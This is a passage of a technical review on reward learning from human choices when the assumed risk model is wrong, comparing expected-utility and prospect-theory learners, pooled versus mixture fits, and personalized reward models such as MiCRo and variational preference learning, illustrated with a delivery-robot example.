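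Tung and colleagues tested no human subjects. Their CPT teachers differ from the EU teacher in curvature and loss aversion as well as in probability weighting, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from weighting. They suggest that the EU learner fits risk-sensitive choices by distorting the reward, which is plausible, but they measured the quality of the chosen actions and did not compare the recovered reward weights with the true ones. Fifty runs are also few for studying rare accidents, because a collision with a 1% chance per run has about a 60% chance of never appearing.

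### When a wrong model is worse than no inference

An older set of simulations comes closer to the idea of types, because it separates identifying the kind of bias from estimating its strength. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases and measured how well a robot could infer their rewards by watching them act. The robot started with a prior over a list of possible reward functions and updated it by Bayes' rule. Its score was the log loss, which is low when the robot gives the true reward a high probability.

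The experiments used three kinds of environment. The first was a set of 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The second was a five-by-five grid of slippery ice with holes to avoid and two rewards to collect. In the third, a simulated car merged between two others.

The standard assumption in this field is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is best for them but make random errors. When the simulated people were systematically biased, a robot that made this assumption did worse than if it had kept its prior and ignored their behaviour. In the grid, for example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

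Evidence can leave a learner with the wrong risk model worse off than no evidence. Suppose the delivery robot starts out thinking a collision is equally likely to be as bad as losing 100 minutes or 790 minutes. It offers the weighting user a 4-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk of collision, and the user accepts. With $\beta = 0.5$, an EU learner gives acceptance a probability of 18% if the value is 100 and 88% if it is 790. The probability of the true value, 100, falls from 50% to 17% after one acceptance and to less than 1% after three. Further acceptances make the learner more confident in the wrong value.

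Chan and colleagues also tested a robot that assumed the right type of bias in the person but the wrong parameter. In many cases, this assumption still worked much better than assuming noisy rationality. Confusing two forms of short-sightedness also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness.

The robot example shows why this often works. Suppose a CPT learner assumes $g = 0.8$ for the user whose true value is 0.61. It infers a collision cost of 235 minutes from the 7.9-minute limit and predicts a limit of about 111 minutes at a 50% risk. This prediction is still far too high, but it is much closer to 45 minutes than the EU learner's 395. However, a learner that overcorrects can do worse than an EU learner. If the user's true value is 0.9, a learner that assumes 0.5 underestimates the limit at a 50% risk by a factor of almost seven, while an EU learner overestimates it by a factor of two.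 So a learner that has to guess $g$ may do better with a mild value than a strong one.

These simulations are less direct evidence about EU and CPT than their terminology suggests. One of the biases, called "prospect", changes only how people value rewards ($v$ in CPT), by compressing gains and losses with a logarithm and multiplying losses by a constant. It does not change how people weight probabilities ($w$).

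The bias closest to probability weighting is "illusion of control", which raises every probability to a power $n$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two outcomes and $n = 0.5$, a 1% chance becomes 9%. Unlike CPT, this formula does not depend on which outcomes are worse.

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more than a rational one if the robot models the bias correctly. In the random problems, this was true of every bias except "prospect", at least at some strength. The same can happen with probability weighting when risks are rare. Suppose the robot must determine whether a collision counts as a loss of 100 or 200 minutes for a user, and can ask only about 1% risks. If the user weights probabilities linearly, the limit is 1 or 2 minutes, and with $\beta = 0.5$ even the best single offer identifies the right answer only 56% of the time. If the user weights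 probabilities by $g$, the limit is 7.9 or 15.8 minutes, and a robot that knows $g$ can identify the right answer 88% of the time with one offer halfway between them.

More recent simulations extend the problem to people who overlook some hazards. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended to ignore ice patches, traffic cones or parked cars. They found that standard methods, which assume full attention, are not guaranteed to recover how such drivers make decisions. For example, a driver who doesn't notice ice will drive over it and can look like someone who doesn't mind skidding.

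Some of the delivery robot's users may ignore a 1% risk, as Tversky and Kahneman warned people might. They would refuse any detour to avoid it, so an EU learner and a CPT learner with Prelec's function would both infer that collisions hardly bother them.

### How much harm a small error can do

No learner will have a perfect model of its user, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

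The discouraging theorem applies when a person chooses from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. For any data set and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the data. Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely that a real person would differ from the model at exactly those actions.

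The encouraging theorem limits the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's probabilities $\tilde\pi$ at the true reward, and is zero when they are identical. The theorem requires that the correct model would identify the reward uniquely, and that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. The constant $c$ measures the strength of this curvature. Roughly, raising an option's reward must never make it less attractive, and the choice probabilities must keep responding to changes in the reward.

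The bound can be very loose for rare risks. For example, suppose an EU learner sees only the weighting user's answers to the 4-minute offer at a 1% risk. The user accepts 88% of the time, but the EU model with the true collision cost of 100 minutes predicts 18%, which gives a $D_{KL}$ of about 1.14. Each comparison multiplies the collision cost by only 0.01, so the answers respond weakly to it and $c$ is only about 0.0000027 over the range from 100 to 790 minutes. The theorem then guarantees that the inferred cost is within about 910 minutes of the truth. The actual error of 690 minutes is within this bound, but the bound is too loose to give pedestrians near the robot much assurance of safety.

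Hong and colleagues also conclude that a better model of the person will steadily improve the inferred reward. Their theorem shows only that the upper limit on the reward error falls as the model improves, and the error itself could temporarily rise while staying below that limit. Their experiments, however, support the conclusion. In small grids, they simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated the role of chance. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, they simulated people who misjudged the effect of the engines or were still learning to play. In all of these experiments, small errors in the model of the person came with small errors in the inferred reward.

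They also collected games from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the position of the pad, and its estimates improved as the researchers moved its model from near-optimal play towards the way these people played. This is encouraging about human error in general, but none of the experiments involved probability weighting. The difference between EU and CPT at a 1% risk isn't a small model error either, so these results don't conflict with the large mistakes in the robot example.

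### Evidence from people's choices

Some of the best evidence that fitting an EU model to real people's choices can give misleading results comes from insurance. *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) studied the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays itself, so a lower deductible means a higher premium. The researchers estimated each household's probability of making a claim from the insurer's records.

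Under expected utility (EU), the estimated coefficient of risk aversion (a measure of how sharply utility curves) was 0.0129. When the model allowed households to distort probabilities, the coefficient fell to about 0.0006, a twentieth of the EU estimate. Households behaved as if a 2% chance of a claim were about 8%, and a 10% chance about 16%. The EU model could represent their caution only as curved utility, so fitting it to their choices produced the larger coefficient.

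As in the robot example, the EU model's predictions were too sensitive to probability. Consider a household that pays $200 for insurance with a $1,000 deductible. Under the estimates with probability distortion, it would pay about $57 more to halve the deductible if its claim probability were 2%, and about $104 more if it were 10%. Under the EU estimate, these amounts would be about $34 and $131.

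Barseghyan and colleagues could separate the two explanations because the insurer offered more than two deductibles. A household's willingness to pay for a single reduction is not enough to separate them, and neither is the 7.9-minute limit. Unlike the robot, the researchers also knew the size of the loss in dollars. But they couldn't distinguish probability weighting from simple mistakes about the risk, since nobody tells households how likely they are to make a claim.

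Health economists face a problem closer to the robot's, because they have to estimate how bad an outcome is. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between living with an illness and a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. Under EU, if the person is indifferent when the treatment succeeds with probability p, then life with the illness has value p on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) used this method with 97 students and also measured each student's probability weighting and loss aversion.

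For a mild illness, the average value was 0.750 under EU. Correcting for probability weighting alone lowered it to 0.643, and correcting for loss aversion as well lowered it to 0.506. The full correction therefore roughly doubled the estimated loss from full health, from 0.250 to 0.494.

The study checked these corrections against a second method, in which students judged how many years of full health are as good as a longer life with the illness. This method involves no probabilities. The two methods should give the same value, but before correction the second one gave 0.665. After both were corrected for prospect theory, the values were 0.506 and 0.492. Even the right type of model can leave a sizeable error if it uses the wrong curve. When the researchers used Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula instead of each student's measured weights, the values still clearly differed, at 0.598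 and 0.496.

Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that the corrected values are right, though. The corrected values depend on an assumption about each person's reference point, and they are further from the official Dutch value for the same illness (0.876) than the uncorrected values are. A later study with the general public, *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, also found that correction lowers health values, mainly because of loss aversion, but it left open whether health economists should make such corrections.

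There is much less evidence from people working with robots. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study, *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, in which ten people held a robot's handle while it moved either towards a target or off to the side. A screen showed the probability of a sideways push, from 10% to 90%, and participants could relax or brace against it in advance. Five braced almost regardless of the probability, while the other five braced more often as it rose.

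The choices don't establish whether these two groups are risk types. The researchers' fitted CPT model explains the constant bracers by giving them almost no dislike of effort, but a large weight on even a 10% chance would explain the same behaviour. One participant said the extra effort didn't matter, which suggests a difference in values. Another trusted themselves more than the robot, and may not have believed the displayed probability. Logistic regression also fitted the choices about as well as CPT did, and CPT's estimated weighting parameters changed considerably with the starting values of the fit.

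To test a reward learner properly, researchers need to know participants' true rewards in advance. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) arranged this by teaching participants the scoring rules of a delivery game before asking them to compare pairs of routes. They studied three assumptions about how people judge a route: by the points it collects, by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible play, or by how much it changes the score the player can expect by the end of the game. The last two are equivalent in a game without chance, such as the one in the two experiments below. The researchers did not study attitudes to risk.

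In one experiment with 124 participants, some people saw each route's points, and others saw its shortfall from the best possible play. People relied more on the quantity they saw, and a learner that assumed they chose by that quantity usually recovered better rewards than it did from people who saw neither. In another experiment, the researchers trained people to judge routes by one of these quantities. Both kinds of training made choices fit the intended rule more closely, but only training in the shortfall rule improved the recovered rewards. A closer match between the person and the assumed model therefore usually helped, but not always. Repeating the experiments with stated collision risks would directly test whether an EU learner inflates a penalty that the experimenters had set.

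## What goes wrong when one risk model is fitted to a mixed population

Most reward learners fit one model to everybody's choices. Suppose half of the delivery robot's users weight probabilities linearly, half weight them with $g = 0.61$, and all of them consider a collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay. To avoid a 1% risk, the linear weighters accept detours of up to 1 minute and the others accept up to 7.9 minutes. The average limit is about 4.45 minutes, so a learner that assumes EU for everyone infers a collision cost of 445 minutes. It then predicts that users will accept a detour of up to 222 minutes to avoid a 50% risk.

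| Collision probability | Linear weighters accept | Weighting users accept | Average | Pooled EU learner predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 min | 3.9 min | 2.0 min | 0.4 min |
| 1% (observed) | 1 min | 7.9 min | 4.45 min | 4.45 min |
| 10% | 10 min | 19 min | 14.5 min | 44.5 min |
| 50% | 50 min | 45 min | 47.5 min | 222 min |

A learner that sees only yes-or-no answers reaches much the same result. With $\beta = 0.5$ per minute, linear weighters accept a 4.45-minute detour 15% of the time and weighting users accept it 85% of the time, so the overall rate is 50%. Near that detour length, each extra minute lowers the overall acceptance rate about half as much as it lowers a single user's rate near their own limit. A Bradley–Terry learner therefore treats part of the difference between the groups as carelessness.

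These users agree only on how bad a collision is. But if the developer fitted EU to each user separately, the single-user mistake from the previous section would make them seem to disagree sharply about safety, with a fitted collision penalty of 100 minutes for half of them and 790 minutes for the rest.

Giving the pooled learner a weighting function fixes part of the problem. If it is trained on choices at several risk levels, it can fit the averages in the table quite well with a collision cost of 100 and a $g$ of about 0.75. The collision cost is then right, but no user has a $g$ of 0.75. At a 1% risk, the robot would accept detours of up to 4.3 minutes, which is too long for half of its users and too short for the rest.

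### Pooled and separate estimates in Beijing

Fehr-Duda and colleagues made this comparison with real choices. They asked 153 people, recruited on two university campuses in Beijing, to value 56 lotteries by choosing between each lottery and a list of 20 sure amounts. Half the lotteries offered gains and half offered losses. An initial payment covered the losses. The researchers fitted CPT once with the same preference parameters for everyone and once as a mixture of two types. In the mixture, 27% of participants weighted probabilities almost linearly and 73% distorted them strongly.

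The table shows the estimates for small stakes. An exponent of 1 means that value is proportional to money, and a slope of 1 again means linear weighting. The last two rows follow from the estimated weighting curves.

| | Everyone pooled | Near-linear group | Weighting group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value exponent, gains | 0.467 | 0.996 | 0.430 |
| Weighting slope, gains | 0.316 | 0.863 | 0.225 |
| Value exponent, losses | 1.165 | 1.157 | 1.177 |
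| Weighting slope, losses | 0.383 | 0.802 | 0.284 |
| Weight on a 5% chance of the larger gain | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Weight on a 5% chance of the larger loss | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The pooled estimates are close to the majority's but misdescribe the near-linear minority. For gains, the pooled exponent implies that doubling a payoff raises its value by only 38%, but for the minority the increase is almost exactly 100%. A learner that relied on the pooled estimates would be wrong about both what people in the minority value and how they treat probabilities.

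For losses, the two groups have almost the same exponent and differ mainly in how they weight probabilities. The robot's users are similar, in that they agree about collisions and differ only in $w$.

The experiment also varied the stakes, with small lotteries that paid at most 55 yuan and large ones that paid up to 950, more than the average participant had available to spend in a month. On average, people were more cautious about large gains than about small ones. The difference came from how the majority group weighted probabilities. Its weight on a 5% chance of a lottery's larger gain fell from 0.39 to 0.29, while the near-linear group's stayed at about 0.06 or 0.07. The value exponents barely changed, although an economist who assumed EU would attribute the extra caution to the utility function. The pooled weight fell from 0.34 to 0.25, so a pooled learner would wrongly predict that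 everyone becomes more cautious as gains grow. For losses, neither group's weighting changed much.

### An attitude to risk that changes sign

The pooled model described most people in Beijing fairly well, but it may have described nobody in a field study. *Choice Under Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor, 2005) analysed choices by 531 people in poor communities in India, Uganda and Ethiopia. Each person made eight choices between pairs of lotteries for substantial sums. The researchers measured the curvature of utility with a coefficient $r$, which is positive if the curve favours safe options and negative if it favours gambles.

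Fitting expected utility (EU) alone gave an estimate of 0.536 for $r$. Fitting prospect theory alone gave similar estimates, between 0.464 and 0.546 depending on the weighting function. But fitting a mixture of the two gave very different estimates, 0.796 for EU and −0.195 for prospect theory.

The weighting function also changed. When prospect theory alone was fitted to all the choices, a 50% chance of winning had an estimated weight of about 0.42. In the mixture model, the weight was only about 0.13. The mixture model's utility curve made gambles more attractive, but its low weights made them less attractive, partly offsetting that effect.

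The reversal is fragile. The lotteries used few distinct probabilities, mostly 25%, 50% and 75%, and the weighting parameters were estimated at the edge of their permitted range, where the researchers couldn't calculate standard errors. Harrison and colleagues also object that the mixture may have assigned the risk-seeking choices to prospect theory simply because the EU part allowed only one attitude to risk. When they let $r$ vary with personal characteristics within prospect theory, its average was still negative (−0.16), but people in Uganda were close to risk neutral.

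Their model also assigns choices to theories, not people, as Harrison and Rutström's does, so the "prospect theory group" is really a set of choices. EU accounted for 46% of them, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 56%. (The abstract puts the EU share at just over 50% of the sample, as does the abstract of the published version, Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor (2010), *Choice under Uncertainty*.)

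Pooling also made a strong age effect in part of the data look like a slight effect in everyone. With EU alone, ten more years of age lowered $r$ by about 0.06. In the mixture, they lowered it by about 0.33 for prospect theory and had no clear effect for EU.

### A pooled reward as a vote

The learners so far were limited to a formula for valuing gambles. A chatbot's reward model can give almost any response any score, but this flexibility doesn't solve the problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what happens when choices depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the learner doesn't see, such as a user's risk type.

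They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward then ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An option's Borda count is its average share of the vote against the options in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a separate, unrestricted score for each option. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any score can improve the fit, which requires that

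$$\sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

for every option $a$. In other words, the reward must predict each option's average vote share correctly, even if it gets individual comparisons wrong. The left side rises with $r(a)$, so an option with a larger vote share must have a higher score.

Suppose 60% of the robot's users are weighting users, 40% are linear weighters, and nobody chooses by mistake. The robot can take the direct route, with a 1% risk of collision, or a 7-minute detour. Weighting users slightly prefer the detour, because to them the direct route is as bad as a 7.9-minute delay. Linear weighters strongly prefer the direct route, because to them it is only as bad as a 1-minute delay. The detour wins 60% of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score. But judged by users' own choices, the direct route is on average only as bad as a 5.1-minute delay, which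 is less than the 7 minutes the detour takes. The detour makes each linear weighter 6 minutes worse off and each weighting user only 0.9 minutes better off.

Another option is a slow version of the direct route, with the same risk and a 2-minute wait. Everyone prefers the ordinary direct route to the slow one.

| | Against direct | Against detour | Against slow direct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
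| Direct | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Detour | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Slow direct | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

(The averages leave out each route's comparison with itself, which adds the same amount to every count.)

The direct route now ranks first, although no user has changed their mind and nobody wants the new route. The fitted reward predicts that 58% of users would choose the direct route over the detour, but only 40% would. The new ranking matches the average cost by luck. Halpern and colleagues discuss the same weakness in language models, which often produce many near-copies of one answer. The number of copies in the data can affect the scores. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, although the developer must first decide what counts as close.

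Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that pooling does little harm if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across options and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. The reward then ranks options by average utility. People with different risk types violate this condition because they disagree only about risky options. Everyone considers a 7-minute detour as bad as a 7-minute delay, but the direct route is as bad as a 1-minute delay for some and a 7.9-minute delay for others.

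### What noise and repeated questions reveal

Noisy choices can help a pooled learner. With $\beta = 0.5$, the weighting users would pick the 7-minute detour over the direct route only 61% of the time, because they barely prefer it, and the linear weighters would pick it 5% of the time. The detour's overall share would be 39%, and the direct route would rank first even without the slow route. People with strong preferences choose more consistently, so the vote shares contain some information about preference strength. This information disappears as choices become more reliable, and above a $\beta$ of about 1.8 the detour ranks first again.

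A theorem by Gölz and colleagues, which Halpern and colleagues survey, shows how much average utility can be lost by fitting one reward model to a mixed population. In the worst case, the ratio of the best option's average utility to that of the option picked by a Bradley–Terry reward grows at least in proportion to choice sensitivity. No method that uses one comparison per person can reduce the worst-case ratio below about half the sensitivity. Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in a direct vote, rather than compressing the votes into scores.

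Collecting more comparisons from each person would help more than adding people. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how often a learner must repeat the same question to each person to rank options by average utility. If the learner made the same offer of the 7-minute detour ten times, a typical weighting user would accept about six times and a linear weighter usually at most once. The learner could use these rates to estimate the strength of each user's preference, then average the estimates across users.

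If $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility that the learner must detect, averaging each person's maximum-likelihood estimate takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ repetitions. Aiyer and Shao found methods needing only about $\log(1/\Delta)$ and proved that no method can do fundamentally better. They assume that the learner knows $\beta$ and that repeated answers are independent. The second assumption is optimistic because people remember their earlier answers. Existing data sets are also far from this design. One from LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three each.

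### When no single reward fits

A pooled reward does preserve some desirable properties. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, so it tends to pick compromises. When each option has its own free score, the pooled reward also respects unanimity, so if everyone prefers the direct route to its slow version, the direct route scores higher.

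Unanimity can fail when the scores have to come from a formula, as they do in any practical system. The pooled EU learner from the start of this section would take a 100-minute detour to avoid a 50% risk, although neither group thinks a detour of more than 50 minutes is worthwhile. That learner had never seen choices at a 50% risk. But Ge and colleagues proved, as Halpern and colleagues explain, that a reward built as a weighted sum of features can rank two options against everyone's wishes even when the learner has seen everyone's choice between them.

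Better features are not enough to solve this problem, as Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. They split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from features that make different options look the same, and richer features reduce it. The second comes from disagreements that no single set of scores can reproduce, and richer features can increase it by making more of these disagreements visible.

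Their simplest example is a cycle, in which two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Two risk types of unequal size can't produce such a cycle if everyone of the same type ranks the options identically and without error, because the majority preference always matches the larger type's ranking. Three types can produce one if none of them is a majority, as was the case with the three types in Lausanne.

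Dong and colleagues tested the idea on simulated choices and on real data, including joke ratings and sushi rankings. As they added features, the first part of the error fell and the second part rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. That minimum probably depends on how they fitted the rewards. A perfectly fitted model could ignore any extra features, so they should not increase its total error on the pooled choices. Giving the robot's reward model the exact collision probability of each route does not let one score represent two ways of weighting that probability.

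### Who bears the error

When one type is much more common, a single model serves that type best at the risk levels in the data. Suppose 80% of the robot's users are weighting users, as the studies of students suggest. The average limit at a 1% risk is then 6.5 minutes, which is 1.4 minutes too short for the majority and 5.5 minutes too long for the linear weighters. A Bradley–Terry learner that estimates the detour users accept half the time gives a limit of about 7 minutes, which is even closer to the majority's.

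But at other risk levels, the predictions can be wrong for the majority too. An EU learner infers a collision cost of about 650 minutes from the 6.5-minute average. At a 50% risk, it then predicts a limit of about 326 minutes, which is about seven times too long for both groups.

The type of harm depends on which group is smaller. If linear weighters are in the minority, the robot wastes their time. If they make up 80% of users, the average limit falls to 2.4 minutes, and the robot refuses a 3-minute detour. This exposes the other 20%, who weight probabilities nonlinearly, to a collision risk they would gladly have taken the detour to avoid.

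*PAFO* (2026), a method for personalized reward models, treats a reward model trained on everybody's data as a model of the majority, and trains it further on the minority's choices to get a second model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that averaging can smooth away rare but important preferences and can also dilute the strong preference of a large subgroup. In the three-route example, the detour ranks second under the reward even though a 60% majority of users prefer it to either version of the direct route.

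Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the minority's problem with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Training the chatbot with a reward model fitted to users' votes makes it mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money. Ranking responses by average utility would avoid this but give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues point out could be dangerous in other settings.

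Liu and colleagues leave open whether a reward model should aim for average utility, a subgroup's utility or each person's own. In the two-route example, the direct route has the lower average cost, but 60% of users prefer the detour, so even a robot with a perfect estimate of the average would choose the wrong route for them. Since each delivery has its own user, the robot doesn't have to choose the same route for everyone.

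## What existing mixture and personalized reward models represent

A robot that picks a route for each user needs a model of how its users differ. The formula for noisy choice has room for three kinds of difference:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[V(A;\, r_i, w_i) - V(B;\, r_i, w_i)]\big)$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward that person $i$ attaches to each outcome, $\beta_i$ is their choice sensitivity, and $w_i$ is how they weight probabilities. Most of the mixture and personalized reward models described below let $r_i$ vary between users or situations, and one lets $\beta_i$ vary. None of them infers a risk type for each user, although other methods may. The closest method is the CPT learner that Tung and colleagues tested, which estimates a simulated teacher's weighting curve together with the reward. It learns from one teacher at a time, so it can't use other people's choices to learn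 about the types in a population.

### MiCRo: a class for each comparison

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture of $K$ Bradley–Terry models to comparisons of chatbot responses. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $a$ and $b$, the model is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,a) - r_k(x,b)\big)$$

Each $r_k$ is a separate reward function. A small neural network, the router, computes the mixing weights from the prompt, whereas the economists' weights were fixed numbers. A coding question and a request for a bedtime story can therefore draw on different reward functions. Training maximises the probability of the recorded picks, with an extra term that pushes the weights towards equality so that no single reward function dominates.

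This formula has no term for the person, so if one user makes ten comparisons, the model draws a new class for each one. Like Harrison and Rutström's mixture, it therefore can't use a person's earlier choices to predict later ones, although its class shares do depend on the question.

A second stage lets the weights depend on extra context $c$, such as an instruction about what the user wants. It uses the Hedge algorithm, which shifts weight towards the reward functions that predicted a choice well:

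$$\mu_k^{\text{new}} = \frac{\mu_k\, p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j \mu_j\, p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that reward function $k$ assigned to the actual choice, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how far one comparison moves the weights. When $\tau = 1$, the update is Bayes' rule for the posterior type probability after a single choice. The router then learns to predict the updated weights from $x$ and $c$. Shen and colleagues suggest that the context could include a user's past interactions, which would make the weights depend on the individual user. In their experiments, however, the context explicitly states the criterion, for example that the user cares about clarity.

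They also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that no richer reward function can remove. Their lower bound on its log loss includes the term

$$2\rho K \,\mathrm{Var}(p_1, \dots, p_K)$$

averaged over prompts, where $p_k$ is now group $k$'s average probability of preferring one response to the other and $\rho$ is a lower limit on every group's share. Suppose half of the robot's users are linear weighters, and the robot makes only one offer, the 4-minute detour to avoid a 1% risk. The two groups accept 18% and 88% of the time, so the term is 0.24. A learner that knows each user's type has an average log loss of 0.43, while a single model that fits the pooled acceptance rate has 0.69. But a mixture whose weights depend only on the offer also predicts the pooled rate, so its loss is 0.69 too. It needs information about who is choosing to do any better.

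Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo on two data sets, HelpSteer2 and RPR, which contain ratings of responses on attributes such as correctness, verbosity and humour. For each attribute, they made a set of comparisons in which the higher-rated response wins, then mixed the sets together. The hidden groups in this test therefore correspond to attributes rather than to groups of people.

The MiCRo paper compares its model with a single reward model and with a mixture whose weights don't depend on the prompt. Another baseline, HyRe, trains an ensemble of reward models and reweights it using a few labelled examples, here 16 per attribute. ARMO is a larger model with access to the attribute ratings themselves. MiCRo's router had 50 examples with context for each attribute.

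| Average accuracy | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| HyRe | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| ARMO | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |

Most of the gain over a single model on RPR comes from having several reward functions, and the router adds about four points. On HelpSteer2, the total gain is two points.

### What the classes turn out to be

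A mixture can predict well without finding meaningful classes. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu et al., 2026) trained MiCRo's architecture on comparisons from four subject areas, such as cooking and fiction, without labelling the areas. MiCRo's router gave its five reward functions almost equal weight on every prompt, and on average the reward functions covered only 42% of the areas. MiCRo's training pushes the weights towards equality, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary mixture trained without that push routed almost as evenly.

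Wang and colleagues then added three training penalties. These push the router to use few reward functions for each prompt but all of them across the data, and push the reward functions to score responses differently from one another. The resulting "sparse" mixture recovered all four areas, but overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.2%.

They also trained the sparse mixture on a large general data set and asked a language model to describe the prompts on which each reward function dominated. The descriptions included competition mathematics, summaries and requests for help with something harmful. These are kinds of request, and the same person could make all of them.

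Distinct classes did make the model easier to personalize. After adaptation on 50 examples for each of seven RPR attributes, the sparse mixture reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for MiCRo and 45.2% for an unadapted single model. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table. In a similar nine-attribute test by Shen and colleagues, a single model trained on the same general data scored 80%. On PersonalLLM, a benchmark with separate users, adaptation raised the sparse mixture's accuracy by 2.5 points and lowered MiCRo's by 0.9.

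### A hidden variable for each person

Variational preference learning, an earlier method, attaches the hidden variable to the person. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network reads several comparisons by the same annotator and returns a probability distribution $q$ over a vector $z$. A reward model then scores each option given $z$. Training maximises

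$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}, z) - r(\text{loser}, z)\big)\Big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \text{record}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when $z$ helps to predict the annotator's choices. The second keeps $q$ close to a shared prior $p(z)$, so it takes evidence to move an annotator's $q$ far from the prior. The distribution $q$ corresponds to the posterior type probabilities in a mixture model, and $p(z)$ corresponds to the mixing weights. Because $z$ is continuous, annotators can differ by degrees. The only extra information the method needs is which comparisons came from the same annotator.

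Poddar and colleagues tested the method in three simulated robot environments and two language tasks, and reported improvements of 10–25% over earlier methods in the language tasks. They say they are modeling differences between potentially rational preferences, not irrationality, and $z$ enters their model only through the reward. But $z$ can also reflect noise in a user's choices, because comparisons determine only the product of choice sensitivity and reward difference. A careless user therefore looks like one who finds all the options about equally good. The method could represent risk types if $z$ also changed how the model values a gamble, and Poddar and colleagues note that the method can work with choice models other than Bradley–Terry.

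Low-rank methods describe each user with a short list of weights on shared reward functions. LoRe, which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one example:

$$r_i(x,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_{ik}\, R_k(x,a)$$

All users' data help estimate the functions $R_k$, so a new user adds only $K$ unknown numbers. The formula resembles a mixture, but it averages scores, whereas a mixture averages choice probabilities. Equal weights in a two-type mixture mean that the user is equally likely to be either type, while in a low-rank model they mean that the user's own reward function is halfway between the two shared functions. For example, if one shared function set the penalty for a collision at 100 minutes and the other at 790, this user's penalty would be 445 minutes.

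The approach closest to the economists' types assigns each person to a single reward model. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this by dividing 21 annotators who had compared summaries into two groups. The groups' models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for one model trained on everybody. All three are barely better than guessing, so this preliminary experiment provides little evidence about whether the groups are real.

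### Results on Personalized RewardBench

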